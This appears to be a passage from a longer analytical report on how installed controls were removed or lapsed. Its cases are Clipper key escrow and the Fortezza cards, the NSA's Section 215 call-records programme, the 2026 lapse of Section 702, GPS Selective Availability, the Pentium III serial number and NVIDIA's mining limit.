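Richard George, the former technical director of the NSA's information assurance directorate, was the only interviewee who said he had not seen industry as a big influence. He called the court rulings the "main driver". He saw a wider public revolt over privacy behind the rulings, and thought it had persuaded the administration that the policy could not work. Jarvis and Martin question whether he could see the lobbying from inside his part of the NSA.

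That doubt is fair, but other witnesses have limitations too. Bidzos, for example, believed that the lobbyists he had mobilised "really made the difference", but he had a motive to remember it that way. McConnell is a stronger witness because he helped run the policy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its opponents' influence.

All the interviewees were describing events from about 25 years earlier. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials may be unable to discuss classified matters or may want to protect their former employers. Only eleven of the 55 people they approached gave interviews, and those eleven include no member of Congress, nobody from Microsoft, and no FBI official apart from Denning, an outside adviser. McConnell's account of the policy papers is useful because he handled them himself, but it relies on his memory of them.

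Jarvis and Martin's published list of interview questions includes direct questions about the influence of industry, private cryptographers, and civil rights groups and their court cases, but none about Congress. Interviewees could have mentioned Congress when asked for the main reason, but their saying little about it is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been asked directly.

The explanations also overlap. McConnell himself said that industry was very effective at building support in Congress, so pressure from Congress may have been one way industry won. Baker thought that neither the privacy groups nor the court cases would have been enough alone, and that the combination of Silicon Valley and the privacy movement made the opposition formidable. The evidence supports the claim that foreign sales mattered a great deal, probably more than anything else, but it does not show that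 the companies would have won without the other opponents.

### What was actually removed

The Clipper phone is a weak counterexample to the idea that controls tend to stay in place once installed, because it was voluntary and the government abandoned it before many people had bought one. Officials could end the program by no longer promoting the chip and leaving their own units in the warehouse. By contrast, CALEA, the 1994 law that required telephone companies to build wiretap access into their networks, stayed in force.

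The Fortezza card is a better example of removing an installed control. Government employees plugged these cards into their computers to encrypt email and other data. The cards used Clipper's secret algorithm, Skipjack, and the same two escrow agents. There were also far more cards than phones. The NSA solicited bids for 750,000 cards, and American Banker's *Spyrus sees more use of top level encryption* reported after the algorithm's release in 1998 that one supplier had delivered 350,000 since 1995. These figures don't show how many cards with escrow were in service in early 1997.

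In February 1997 the Defense Department confirmed that it would remove the escrow software from its cards, according to Nextgov's *DOD sinks the Clipper* (1997). Two months later, Layten told a cryptography mailing list that technicians were loading new firmware without the access field onto existing cards (*Escrow agencies closed?*, 1997). Another member had heard that the escrow offices at Commerce and the Treasury had shut. Nobody in the exchange mentioned what had happened to the stored keys.

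Rescorla (1999), in *Fortezza LEAF suppression*, later explained on the same list that the cards had always accepted firmware updates if they carried a valid digital signature. Another member noted that owners had to send their cards back to the vendor for the change. Mailing-list messages are weak evidence, but these fit the press report. If they are right, the government removed the escrow capability from cards already in use, and the cards kept working.

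Two things made the removal easier than it would have been for a consumer product. The Defense Department, which ordered the removal, owned the cards and could tell its staff to hand them in. The designers had made the firmware replaceable, apparently for ordinary upgrades, whereas a Clipper chip's unique key was permanent. The department may also have intended a replacement, since Nextgov's *NSA expands Fortezza* (1997) reported in June that one was likely.

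In June 1998 the department announced in *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) that the NSA would make Skipjack public. Diffie and Landau think the main reason was that software encryption would be cheaper than cards for military email. Publication made escrow harder to restore, since anyone could now write a version of Skipjack without the access field.

### Whether covert access took its place

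In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed programmes that gave the government other ways to read private communications. PRISM, which NSA documents date to 2007, collected emails, chats and files from large internet companies. Journalists described it as direct access to the companies' systems, but Google and Apple denied taking part. Under BULLRUN, the NSA and its British counterpart worked to defeat encryption. They used powerful computers, secretly influenced encryption standards, and arranged with companies to put weaknesses into their products, among other methods. A British document from 2010 described about a decade of such work, which suggests it began around 2000.

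Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument over key escrow. The timing fits, and the aim of adding hidden weaknesses to commercial products resembles Clipper's. But this is their inference, and they cite no document in which an official gives Clipper's failure as a reason for BULLRUN or PRISM. The NSA would have had a strong motive to attack encryption anyway, because more and more of the world's communications used it.

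Clipper also had a different purpose from BULLRUN and PRISM. It was mainly for domestic police with a court order, and officials told the National Research Council that it was more or less irrelevant to foreign intelligence. BULLRUN and PRISM were intelligence programmes, and neither restored the routine access to encrypted phone calls that the FBI had wanted. They were at most a partial replacement for Clipper, but they were harder to remove, because buyers can't refuse a secret weakness and companies can't lobby against it until somebody discloses it.

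## What official audits show about the end of the Section 215 phone-records programme

The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records was another of the secret programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. Landau and Lubin (2020) write in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* that the intelligence agencies had largely not anticipated the strong public reaction. Official auditors later showed what the programme's successor cost and produced, which nobody has managed for the covert work against encryption.

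People use "Section 215" to mean three things, which ended at different times. The records power, which covered far more than phone records, lasted from 2001 to March 2020. The bulk programme relied on that power until Congress banned bulk collection in a 2015 law. The same law created the narrower call-records system, which ended in practice when the NSA stopped using it in early 2019.

### From bulk collection to two steps of contacts

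The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Liu notes that it did not rely on Section 215 at first. The government started getting Section 215 orders for the records in 2006, more than four years after the collection began. The records showed which numbers called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 prohibited orders limited only by a phone company's name or a broad area such as a state, and required the government to name a specific person, account, address or device. It replaced the bulk programme with a call-records system that preserved contact chaining, the technique of tracing a suspect's network through phone calls. The law's sponsors added this system as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*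 by POGO, a group that monitors the US government.

Under the new system, the government had to show the surveillance court a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was associated with a foreign power, or its agent, engaged in international terrorism. If the court agreed, phone companies had to supply the records of that number and of every number in contact with it, for up to 180 days. If the approved number belonged to a man who had called his dentist, the NSA would first get the records of his calls to the dentist, and then the records of the dentist's calls to all the other patients, without needing the court's approval for the dentist's number.

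If a target was in contact with 200 numbers, and each of those with 200 others, a single order reaching two steps out could cover 40,000 numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. The 2018 total came from only 14 court orders. FCW, a government technology trade publication, reports that there were 11 targets that year, or about 39 million records per target. These totals include duplicates, so the number of separate calls was lower.

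### What the auditors found

The board began its audit in January 2019, shortly before the NSA suspended the system, and published it in 2020. It found that the system had cost more than $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million per report. The NSA told the board that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands of reports from a programme of similar length and cost. Klein, the board's chairman, gave a lower range of hundreds or thousands in his own statement. Over the same period, the NSA issued 12,474 reports based at least partly on another surveillance power, Section 702, counting only those that concerned an American.

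Most of the 15 reports were charts of a suspect's contacts. One report followed a machete attack on a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two followed the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. The others covered people with suspected links to terrorism, including someone the NSA believed was recruiting for the Islamic State.

The FBI received all the reports and later reviewed what they had added. Eleven repeated information already in its files, and it had obtained the contents of two more through other legal processes. The remaining two contained new information. The FBI used one to check on a person and decided to take no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

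Even that investigation is weak evidence that the system's special feature, the second step, was useful. The relevant information came from the first step and from a different legal authority, and the board notes that the FBI can get first-step records in other ways, such as a grand jury subpoena. Agents can then seek further orders one contact at a time. This is slower than receiving both steps at once, but it lets a judge or prosecutor ask about the dentist before investigators get the other patients' calls.

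The NSA told the board that one reason for the low yield was that people also communicated in other ways, so telephone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole social network. Its analysts hesitated to rely on the records alone because they knew that some were wrong.

Wrong records were also a legal problem, because the NSA repeatedly received records it had no authority to collect. In June 2018 it announced that technical irregularities in the phone companies' data had led to unauthorised collection, and that it was deleting three years' worth of records. The two-step design made such errors worse. Greg Nojeim, a privacy lawyer, told FCW that one bad record in the first step could generate a huge number in the second. If a phone company wrongly listed a stranger's number among the suspect's contacts, it would then send the NSA the stranger's call records too.

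The audit has some limits as evidence. Many of its figures come from briefings by the NSA and the FBI, although the board's staff read 14 of the 15 reports themselves. Neither agency knew of any feedback recorded at the time on how useful the reports were, so the FBI had to judge this afterwards. By then the NSA had suspended the system and had some reason to make that decision look sensible. But the administration wanted Congress to renew the legal authority, which gave officials a reason to look for successes.

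The number of reports is also a crude measure of the programme's value, because one report that stops an attack may be worth more than thousands that don't. The FBI's review partly answers this objection, because the FBI looked for useful information and found it in only two reports. One of those reports led to an investigation, but the published audit does not disclose the outcome.

### Why the system closed before the law expired

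According to PCLOB, the NSA said it suspended the system after weighing its intelligence value against its cost and the problems with compliance and unreliable data. The agency decommissioned the equipment and deleted most of the records while the law still permitted the system.

Removal was easier here than for the owners of the imaginary excavators, partly because the NSA both chose whether to run the system and paid for much of it, including staff time, equipment and the work of correcting errors. If the phone companies or their customers had paid for everything, the NSA might have decided that 15 reports in four years justified keeping the system.

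Even so, the NSA kept the system going for more than three years. The board had the impression that the agency felt obliged to use every available authority against terrorism, in case the records revealed a plot it would otherwise have missed. This fits the idea that officials keep weak safeguards because they fear blame for dropping them. The collection errors probably changed the agency's decision, because officials could then also be blamed for keeping the system. This is an inference from the NSA's stated reasons, as the agency didn't say how much each one counted.

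Neither the courts nor customers switching phone companies forced the decision. A majority of the board concluded that the system was constitutional, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1979 that callers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. Companies that received orders generally couldn't disclose them, so callers had no way to look for a company outside the system.

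Two board members, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, questioned the point of a constitutional analysis when the NSA had already suspended collection. The majority replied that Congress was considering whether to renew the law, and that the government could restart the system if Congress renewed it. Restarting would be harder because the equipment had been decommissioned, but it would still be legal.

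The Trump administration asked Congress to renew the authority permanently even though the NSA was no longer using it. An agency can have good reasons to give up a capability and still lobby to keep the authority for it, because equipment needs staff and a budget, while an unused law costs the agency almost nothing and might be useful one day.

On March 11, 2020, the House passed a bill that would have ended the authority for the call-records system and renewed the broader records power with some changes. The digital-rights group EFF thought the changes were too modest and joined other groups and four senators in calling for a proper debate in the Senate (EFF, 2020). The deadline for renewal passed four days after the House vote without an agreement.

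The Senate passed an amended version of the bill on May 14, and President Trump then threatened to veto it. The House asked for negotiations with the Senate on June 1, but no agreement followed. Section 215 expired because of a broader dispute about surveillance law, more than a year after the NSA had stopped collecting call records for its own reasons. If Congress and the president had agreed that spring, Section 215 would probably have survived, but the call-records system would still have been gone.

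### Renewals and the lapse of 2015

The eight extensions of Section 215 that Liu cites, counted from the original expiry date at the end of 2005, varied widely in length.

| New expiry date | Approximate time added |
|---|---|
| February 3, 2006 | 1 month |
| December 31, 2009 | 3 years 11 months |
| February 28, 2010 | 2 months |
| February 28, 2011 | 1 year |
| May 27, 2011 | 3 months |
| June 1, 2015 | 4 years |
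| December 15, 2019 | 4 years 6 months |
| March 15, 2020 | 3 months |

Half of these extensions lasted about three months or less. Congress put the extension that ran to February 2010 in a defence spending law, and the last one in a temporary government funding measure. According to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), when members called for reforms, Congress usually extended the existing powers for a limited time until it adopted some. A member could vote for such an extension without supporting the power, just to avoid letting it lapse or holding up the defence budget. The eight renewals therefore don't show that Congress reviewed the power eight times.

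The deadline of June 1, 2015 mattered more. Controversy over Snowden's disclosures had complicated the renewal, and the powers lapsed. A day later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which restored them and banned bulk collection. Because defenders of the bulk programme also wanted the rest of Section 215 back, the deadline gave critics bargaining power.

The lapse itself changed little. PBS's *With or Without the Patriot Act* pointed out at the time that the expired powers had a grandfather clause, so the government could argue that existing investigations were unaffected. The FBI could also still use national security letters, which let any of its offices demand certain customer records from phone and internet companies without going to court. PBS cites an EFF estimate that the government had issued more than 300,000 of these letters in ten years.

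### What survived the expiry in 2020

Section 215 has expired, but its grandfather clause for older investigations and offences has no end date. According to The New York Times, the FBI keeps open-ended investigations into groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and into the Russian and Chinese intelligence services. If someone joined one of those groups in 2026, agents might be able to treat the case as part of an investigation opened before the law expired.

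EFF warned that broad use of the exception would defeat Congress's purpose, and urged the surveillance court to set public limits on it. The Department of Justice's October 2020 account of limited use is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only the first seven months, when almost any serious investigation would have started before the deadline. The exception should matter less as old investigations close, though they may stay open.

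Investigators also had other ways to get many of the same records. The Department of Justice named grand jury subpoenas, national security letters and a type of order from ordinary federal courts as possible substitutes for the business-records power. It described a gap only for the "lone wolf" power, another provision that expired on the same day. That power allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect without evidence linking the suspect to a group or government. According to Liu, the department had acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used the lone-wolf power in an investigation.

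The official figures suggest that the government now rarely uses what remains of the records power. The Department of Justice reports that the surveillance court approved three applications for business records in 2025 and denied none. The number alone doesn't show whether the applications relied on the narrower law from before 2001 or on the grandfather clause. It is also a poor guide to how many people the orders affected, since the government collected 434 million call records under 14 orders in 2018.

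The grandfather clause may have kept even the two-step authority in force for older terrorism investigations, which could have preserved the call-records system for years. But the clause had little practical effect on that system because the equipment was gone, and the NSA would have had to rebuild it to restart a programme that had already disappointed the agency.

### Section 702 after its lapse

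Section 702 went through the same layers in the opposite order. Congress passed it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies obtain from American communications companies the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves a certification, lasting up to a year, that sets out the procedures for choosing targets and handling their data, so the agencies don't need a separate court order for each person.

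The agencies had an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They collect targets' conversations with Americans, and the FBI can search the collected data for an American's messages without a warrant. Each party in Congress has been divided for years over whether the FBI should need one.

In 2026 Congress had been extending Section 702 for short periods when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats who might have supported renewal then turned against it. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republican senators joined Democrats on June 5 to block an extension. On June 11 the House also rejected a short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed.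 Section 702 expired the next day.

Collection continued because a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies must still obey directives under that certification and are still legally protected when they do. The court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. The certification approves procedures, not a list of names, so the agencies can presumably keep adding targets.

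Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) noted in July that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. However, in a close precedent, a company resisted a directive in 2008 after the law that preceded Section 702 had expired, and the surveillance court ruled that a similarly worded transition clause kept the directive in force. A higher court upheld the decision without addressing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. The government therefore has the stronger argument, though a company could raise the issue again.

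As of December 4, 2026, Congress had still not restored Section 702, and collection was continuing. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director had written to Congress in November asking it to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to restore it before the newly elected Congress took over. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought tighter limits, opposed renewal without major reforms.

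One plan was to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, much as Congress had done with Section 215 in 2009. Baratta (2026) argues in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if left to decide. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

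The sunset clause set a date of June 12, 2026, but if Congress does nothing, the existing court orders allow collection until March 17, 2027, about nine months later. The length of the delay depends on when the court last approved a certification. If the court had approved one on June 11, collection could have continued for almost a year. A legislature that wants collection to stop on the sunset date has to make the court orders end on that date too.

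On paper, Section 702 could end more completely than Section 215 did, provided that Congress does not intervene. Section 215's grandfather clause applies to investigations, which can stay open indefinitely, whereas Section 702's transition clause applies to orders that last at most a year.

### Whether these lapses are dangerous or nominal

Supporters of Section 702 say its lapse is a serious danger. The three officials warned in their letter that delay would put lives at risk in the United States and among troops abroad. House Speaker Mike Johnson said before the lapse that roughly 65% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the authority. Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees, were worried enough to ask the administration to prepare alternatives, including a possible executive order.

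Others think the lapse is mostly nominal, at least for now. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, pointed to the court's certification and said the programme was "not really dark". Roll Call found that urgency in Congress had faded by July, partly because collection had continued. The FBI's open-ended investigations support a similar view of Section 215.

The two sides are partly talking about different dates. Until March 2027, the lapse gives companies some room to challenge directives and gives Congress a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't stop the agencies from collecting. The Congressional Research Service explains that after that, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would probably not meet that standard. Even if all of them did, the court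 would need more than nine years to approve the applications at a rate of 100 a day.

The 65% figure is still a poor measure of what the government would lose without Section 702. It indicates how much of the briefing draws on Section 702, but some of that information might be available from other sources. This was a major problem with the call-records system, where 13 of the 15 reports gave the FBI only information it already had or could get elsewhere. Section 702 produces far more intelligence, though, so it would be rash to assume that most of it is equally redundant.

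At least one privacy group, EFF, saw value in Section 215's expiry. It acknowledged at the end of 2020 that the government kept powerful tools, but argued that Congress could now discuss, without a deadline, whether the lost powers were needed. Once a power expires, its supporters have to pass a new law to restore it, instead of its opponents having to resist each extension. Section 215's supporters had not passed such a law a year later.

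Congress and the agencies can also reduce the use of a power without letting it expire. FBI searches for Americans' communications in the Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, while the law was in force. In 2024, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for these searches into law. That can't explain the whole decline, because the count had already fallen to 5,518 that year and then rose.

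The agencies still have Section 702 in practice, so the months since June 2026 don't show how the country would manage without it. The 2020 sunset date of the call-records system doesn't show how the country would manage without that system either, because the NSA had stopped collecting a year earlier. If Congress does not act, new Section 702 collection will end after March 17, 2027, and the agencies will have to work without it for the first time.

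## Controls switched off in satellites and processors already in use

The NSA could take its call-records system out of service because it controlled the equipment. GPS satellites, Intel's Pentium III and some of NVIDIA's graphics cards had controls built into hardware that was already in use and hard to reach. The satellites orbit 20,200 kilometres up, where no one can service them, and a processor maker can't open its customers' computers to remove a circuit. In all three cases someone switched off or restricted the control without touching the hardware, and later models came without it.

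### How the government blurred the GPS signal

A GPS receiver works out where it is by timing radio signals from several satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. If a satellite's clock signal is wrong by a tenth of a microsecond, the calculated distance is wrong by about 30 metres.

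Selective Availability deliberately introduced errors into civilian GPS positions. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing paper from 2000, the satellites varied their clock signals and broadcast slightly false data about their orbits. The errors followed a code, so authorised military receivers could remove them. Civilian receivers could not, and the errors changed in a way that stopped users from quickly averaging them out. The resulting horizontal error was within about 100 metres 95% of the time.

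The control began on March 25, 1990. That September the government set the error to zero for the military operation against Iraq, and it restored the usual level on July 1, 1991. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the government paused the control because US forces did not have enough receivers that could remove the error.

### Why the error became less useful

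Civilians soon got around the error with differential GPS, in which a reference station at a precisely surveyed spot compares its true distance from each satellite with the distance implied by the satellite's signal. If the signal makes a satellite seem 60 metres too far away, the station broadcasts that figure, and a boat nearby subtracts 60 metres from its own measurement. This corrects both deliberate and natural errors. It gave positions accurate to between one and seven metres, which was better than the basic signal provided even without Selective Availability.

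Some of these services were commercial, but the US Coast Guard ran one and the Federal Aviation Administration was building another. Two civilian agencies were therefore spending public money partly to correct an error the military had added. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), a transportation official said his department was spending $100 million to $120 million on such systems that year. Much of that spending would have been needed anyway, because the systems also warn pilots and ships' crews when a satellite signal is faulty, and landing an aircraft requires more precision than basic GPS offers.

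The Defense Department still thought the error worth keeping in 1995. It argued that an enemy was more likely to use the ordinary signal, which took less effort and skill than differential GPS, and that US forces could jam or destroy any correction stations an enemy set up. The National Research Council's committee disagreed, reasoning that any enemy capable of operating GPS-guided weapons could also obtain corrections, and that small, low-power stations would be hard to find. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, also offered an undegraded signal to anyone with the right receiver.

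To stop enemies from using GPS freely, the committee wanted US forces to jam the civilian signal in the area of a conflict, which would also defeat differential GPS, and to train and equip themselves to work without that signal. It recommended setting the error to zero at once and deactivating the feature after three years. Until then, the president and the secretary of defence would keep the power to restore the error.

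This argument was persuasive as a case for replacing the control, since jamming would deny an enemy more than the deliberate error did. It was weaker as a case that the error had no value, because the committee mostly addressed what enemies could do, while the Defense Department's concern was what they were likely to do. Evidence on their likely behaviour came later.

### The decision to switch it off

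In March 1996 the government adopted a slower version of this advice. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced an intention to stop using Selective Availability within a decade, and required the president to decide every year from 2000 whether to continue using it. It also instructed the Defense Department, which would lose the control, to develop other ways of preventing hostile use of GPS, so the department had up to ten years to prepare a substitute. The yearly review began with a stated aim of ending the control, unlike the yearly renewal of a national emergency, which carries no presumption that the emergency should end.

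The Defense Department needed only four years. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters at the White House briefing that in December 1998 he had asked the military's joint staff for a plan. Working groups that included the armed services and the intelligence agencies worked on it until February 2000, when the joint staff recommended setting the error to zero.

Money said the timing had depended only on whether the military could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular area. The last convincing test took place shortly before the joint staff reported. He would not explain the method but said that if the military used it in the Balkans, people in Berlin or Athens would notice nothing.

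Declassified memos from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) largely support this account. William Cohen, the secretary of defence, concluded that Selective Availability offered "minimal military utility" and that the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed it. In a memo of April 26, 2000, staff conceded that the decision was "not risk-free". But they cited a recent assessment that enemy weapons using GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected, evidence on enemy behaviour that was missing from the argument in 1995.

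The president's advisers also wrote in the memos that they hoped to discourage Europe from building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, which it was then considering. Officials played down this reason in public. At the briefing three days later, a reporter asked whether rival systems had helped prompt the decision. James Baker, who headed the government's ocean and weather agency, replied that they were "not really a driver". The NASA administrator then flew to a navigation conference in Edinburgh to deliver the news. *Deselecting Unavailability*, a retrospective published ten years later in the trade magazine Inside GNSS, called the timing of his appearance "hardly coincidental".

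The two accounts are compatible if Galileo influenced the timing or publicity of the decision more than the decision itself. The memo to the president mentions Galileo only after the military and economic arguments, and the United States had promised the change in its 1996 policy, before Galileo was a serious programme. The documents don't show how much Galileo mattered. The library still withholds nearly all of Cohen's two-page recommendation, which probably has the fullest account of the military's reasoning. As an attempt to stop Galileo, the decision failed, because Europe went ahead.

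On April 28, 2000, President Clinton ordered the Defense Department to set the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals to zero on all satellites within a ten-hour window on May 2. The Air Force did this by sending commands from the ground. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, called the change "essentially a software fix" with a negligible cost. More than four million receivers were thought to be in use, and none of their owners had to do anything.

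### What receivers recorded

*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a government page, compares full days of readings from before and after the change. They come from a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, which recorded its apparent position every 30 seconds. The radius of the circle containing 95% of the positions fell from 45.0 metres on May 1 to 6.3 metres on May 3, reducing the circle's area by about 98%.

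Erlanger's receiver was better than most because it used two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. Ordinary civilian receivers could not do this, and officials promised their users an accuracy of only 10 to 20 metres. Other equipment improved similarly, however. The FAA was testing a receiver that combined GPS with GLONASS. When the deliberate error was removed, the receiver's horizontal error fell from 37.3 metres to 7.32, and its vertical error fell from 84.0 metres to 28.8. The testers also noticed what looked like a consistent bias in its data that the larger error had hidden.

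Ten stations besides Erlanger, from Antarctica to the Norwegian Arctic, recorded the same sudden improvement at about 04:05 Universal Time on May 2, over a minute or two. This rules out a local change at Erlanger, such as an antenna repair, and no weather or equipment fault would affect all the stations at once. It is beyond reasonable doubt that the government had stopped adding the error.

Measurements from GPS receivers can't show why the deliberate error stopped. The curve would have been the same whether the motive was safety at sea, fear of Galileo or a budget cut, so the explanation has to come from documents and witnesses. The measurements also don't show that the error was gone for good. A good receiver would also have shown an improvement in September 1990, and the error was back less than a year later.

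The order of April 2000 barred the Defense Department from doing anything "which would prevent Selective Availability from being reactivated in the future". The advisers' memo argued that removing the feature would be costly and that keeping it might help against a sudden, unexpected threat. Earlier drafts had described its use much more broadly, as helpful whenever national interests were threatened. The feature also shared a module with the system that protects military receivers from counterfeit signals, and the government wanted to keep that system working.

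### Building satellites without it

Civilian users still had to trust the government not to restore the deliberate error. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) acknowledged that this uncertainty had worried them for some time. That September, the department announced that the next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the feature. It admitted that this would not materially improve the system's performance, since the deliberate error was already set to zero.

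The announcement coincided with the Air Force's invitation to companies to bid for GPS III, which was probably the cheapest time to drop the feature. Omitting it from a specification costs very little, but removing it from a finished design requires new engineering and testing, and removing it from a satellite in orbit may be impossible.

It was also slow. The first GPS III satellite was launched in 2018, 11 years after the announcement and 18 years after the switch-off. Between 2010 and 2016 the government was still launching the previous type, Block IIF. The official page *Space Segment* lists "No Selective Availability" as a feature of GPS III but of no earlier type, so those satellites were presumably built with the capability.

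Most GPS satellites in use are still of types that predate GPS III. *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026), a Space Force presentation from April, lists 32 satellites, nine of them GPS III. The Space Force retired one of the oldest that month. By July, the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *GPS Constellation* listed 31 satellites in service, of which 22, or about 71%, were of the older types. Neither source indicates whether operators could still turn the error on in those 22, or whether the ground software still supports it.

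Satellites can also last well beyond their design lives. Four of the 22 are of a type launched between 1997 and 2004 and designed to last seven and a half years. The Space Force plans to build up to 22 satellites of the next version, GPS IIIF, and expects the first to be ready for launch in 2027. The last satellite from before the 2007 decision could therefore remain in orbit well into the 2030s, more than thirty years after the government stopped using the control.

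### The Pentium III serial number

Intel gave up a control much faster, but it did so under public pressure and had less power over the devices. In January 1999 it announced that its next processor, the Pentium III, would carry a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel thought online shops could use the number to help confirm a customer's identity and companies could use it to keep track of their computers. The chip went on sale at the end of February.

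The number could be used to track users because any program running on the computer could read it from the processor and send it elsewhere, although the number transmitted nothing by itself. If several websites persuaded a visitor to run such a program, they could compare their records and recognise the same machine. Unlike a cookie, the small file that a website leaves on a computer to recognise it later, the number could not be deleted.

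EPIC, the privacy group that had campaigned against Clipper, and another group, Junkbusters, called for a boycott within days of the announcement. They changed Intel's slogan to "Big Brother Inside". Intel quickly agreed that the number should be off by default and offered software to turn it off. Computer makers could also turn it off in the firmware that starts the machine. The campaigners kept up the boycott because they wanted the feature removed from the chip.

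The critics had a point about the mechanism, because the processor still started with the number readable. At each start, the firmware or Intel's utility had to set a switch inside the chip that hid the number, and the switch stayed set until the next restart. The number was therefore "off by default" only if that software worked. In February 1999 the German computer magazine *c't* reported that a program could make the number readable again without the user's knowledge.

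Intel supplied most of the world's PC processors at the time, so the Pentium III's serial number was bound to reach millions of people. In April 2000 the company said it would leave the feature out of its next generation of processors, and the Pentium 4 came out that November without it. Pentium III machines already sold kept their serial numbers, which owners could hide but Intel had no practical way to remove.

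It is hard to tell how much the boycott itself contributed. Intel changed the default setting so soon after the protest that another explanation is unlikely. But it decided to drop the feature more than a year later, when it had also had time to see whether shops and software companies wanted it. The feature brought in little money and a lot of bad publicity, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered more to Intel's decision. Buyers could also choose processors from Intel's rival AMD, but that doesn't show that many did.

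Intel later returned to the idea in a narrower form. Since the early 2010s, some of its server processors have carried a "protected processor inventory number", which helps operators identify a faulty chip. Ordinary programs can't read it, and whoever administers the server can leave it disabled or lock it. Since the owner normally controls access, the number is closer to an inventory label than to a replacement for the Pentium III number. But it shows that designers can bring back a feature that was left out of an earlier generation.

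### NVIDIA's limit on mining

NVIDIA's control restricted what buyers could do with a product they owned. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by repeatedly running a particular calculation on their cards, and their income depended on how many times per second a card could run it, known as its hash rate. NVIDIA wanted more cards to go to gamers. It also had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart, because it was introducing a separate line of processors for miners.

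NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining first appeared in February 2021 on a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060. When the driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, detected signs of Ethereum mining, it cut the hash rate by about half. Games still ran at full speed. NVIDIA said the driver, chip and firmware checked one another, so users could not remove the limit just by altering the driver.

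In May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". It did not impose the limit on cards of those models that people had already bought, so buyers could generally know what they were getting. Models released later that year also had the limit. In total, probably millions of cards had it.

The limit lost its purpose on September 15, 2022, when Ethereum changed how it confirms transactions and stopped using mining. In October, NVIDIA released a driver that no longer enforced the limit, which users had partly defeated even before Ethereum changed. The timing suggests that NVIDIA lifted it mainly because Ethereum mining had ended, although the company also had a large stock of cards to sell and no longer had a shortage to manage.

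Until its owner installed the new driver, a card still slowed down when it detected that kind of mining. The update did not change the chip, so any part of the checks built into the silicon remained there, unused. NVIDIA's next generation of cards, which went on sale the same month, did not have the limit.

In 2025, NVIDIA warned that a hardwired kill switch would be permanent. Its own limit on cryptocurrency mining was easy to lift because part of it was in software that the company could replace. For the same reason, NVIDIA could have reimposed the limit in a later driver, at least on the computers of people who installed it.

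### A changed setting, a dormant feature and a new design

The three cases followed much the same course, at very different speeds.

| Control | Change to devices in use | What remained in them | First new generation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS Selective Availability | Error set to zero by command, May 2000 | The ability to add the error again | GPS III, first launched in 2018 |
| Pentium III serial number | Hidden by default, 1999 | The number and the means of reading it | Pentium 4, November 2000 |
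| NVIDIA mining limit | Driver update, October 2022 | The chip's part in the checks | RTX 40 series, October 2022 |

Changing a setting remotely is quick and cheap, but the number of devices the change reaches depends on who runs them. The Air Force operated every GPS satellite, so one set of commands ended the error worldwide. Intel and NVIDIA had sold their products, so they needed computer makers or millions of owners to apply the change, and some owners never install updates.

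A feature that has been switched off is still present, and the risk to users depends on who can switch it back on. For GPS, that was the US government, and doing so would have damaged its reputation and disrupted airlines, phone networks and rescue services. On the Pentium III, potentially any program that could get around the software switch could reactivate the serial number. That risk was harder to manage, even though a readable serial number would do much less harm than a degraded navigation signal.

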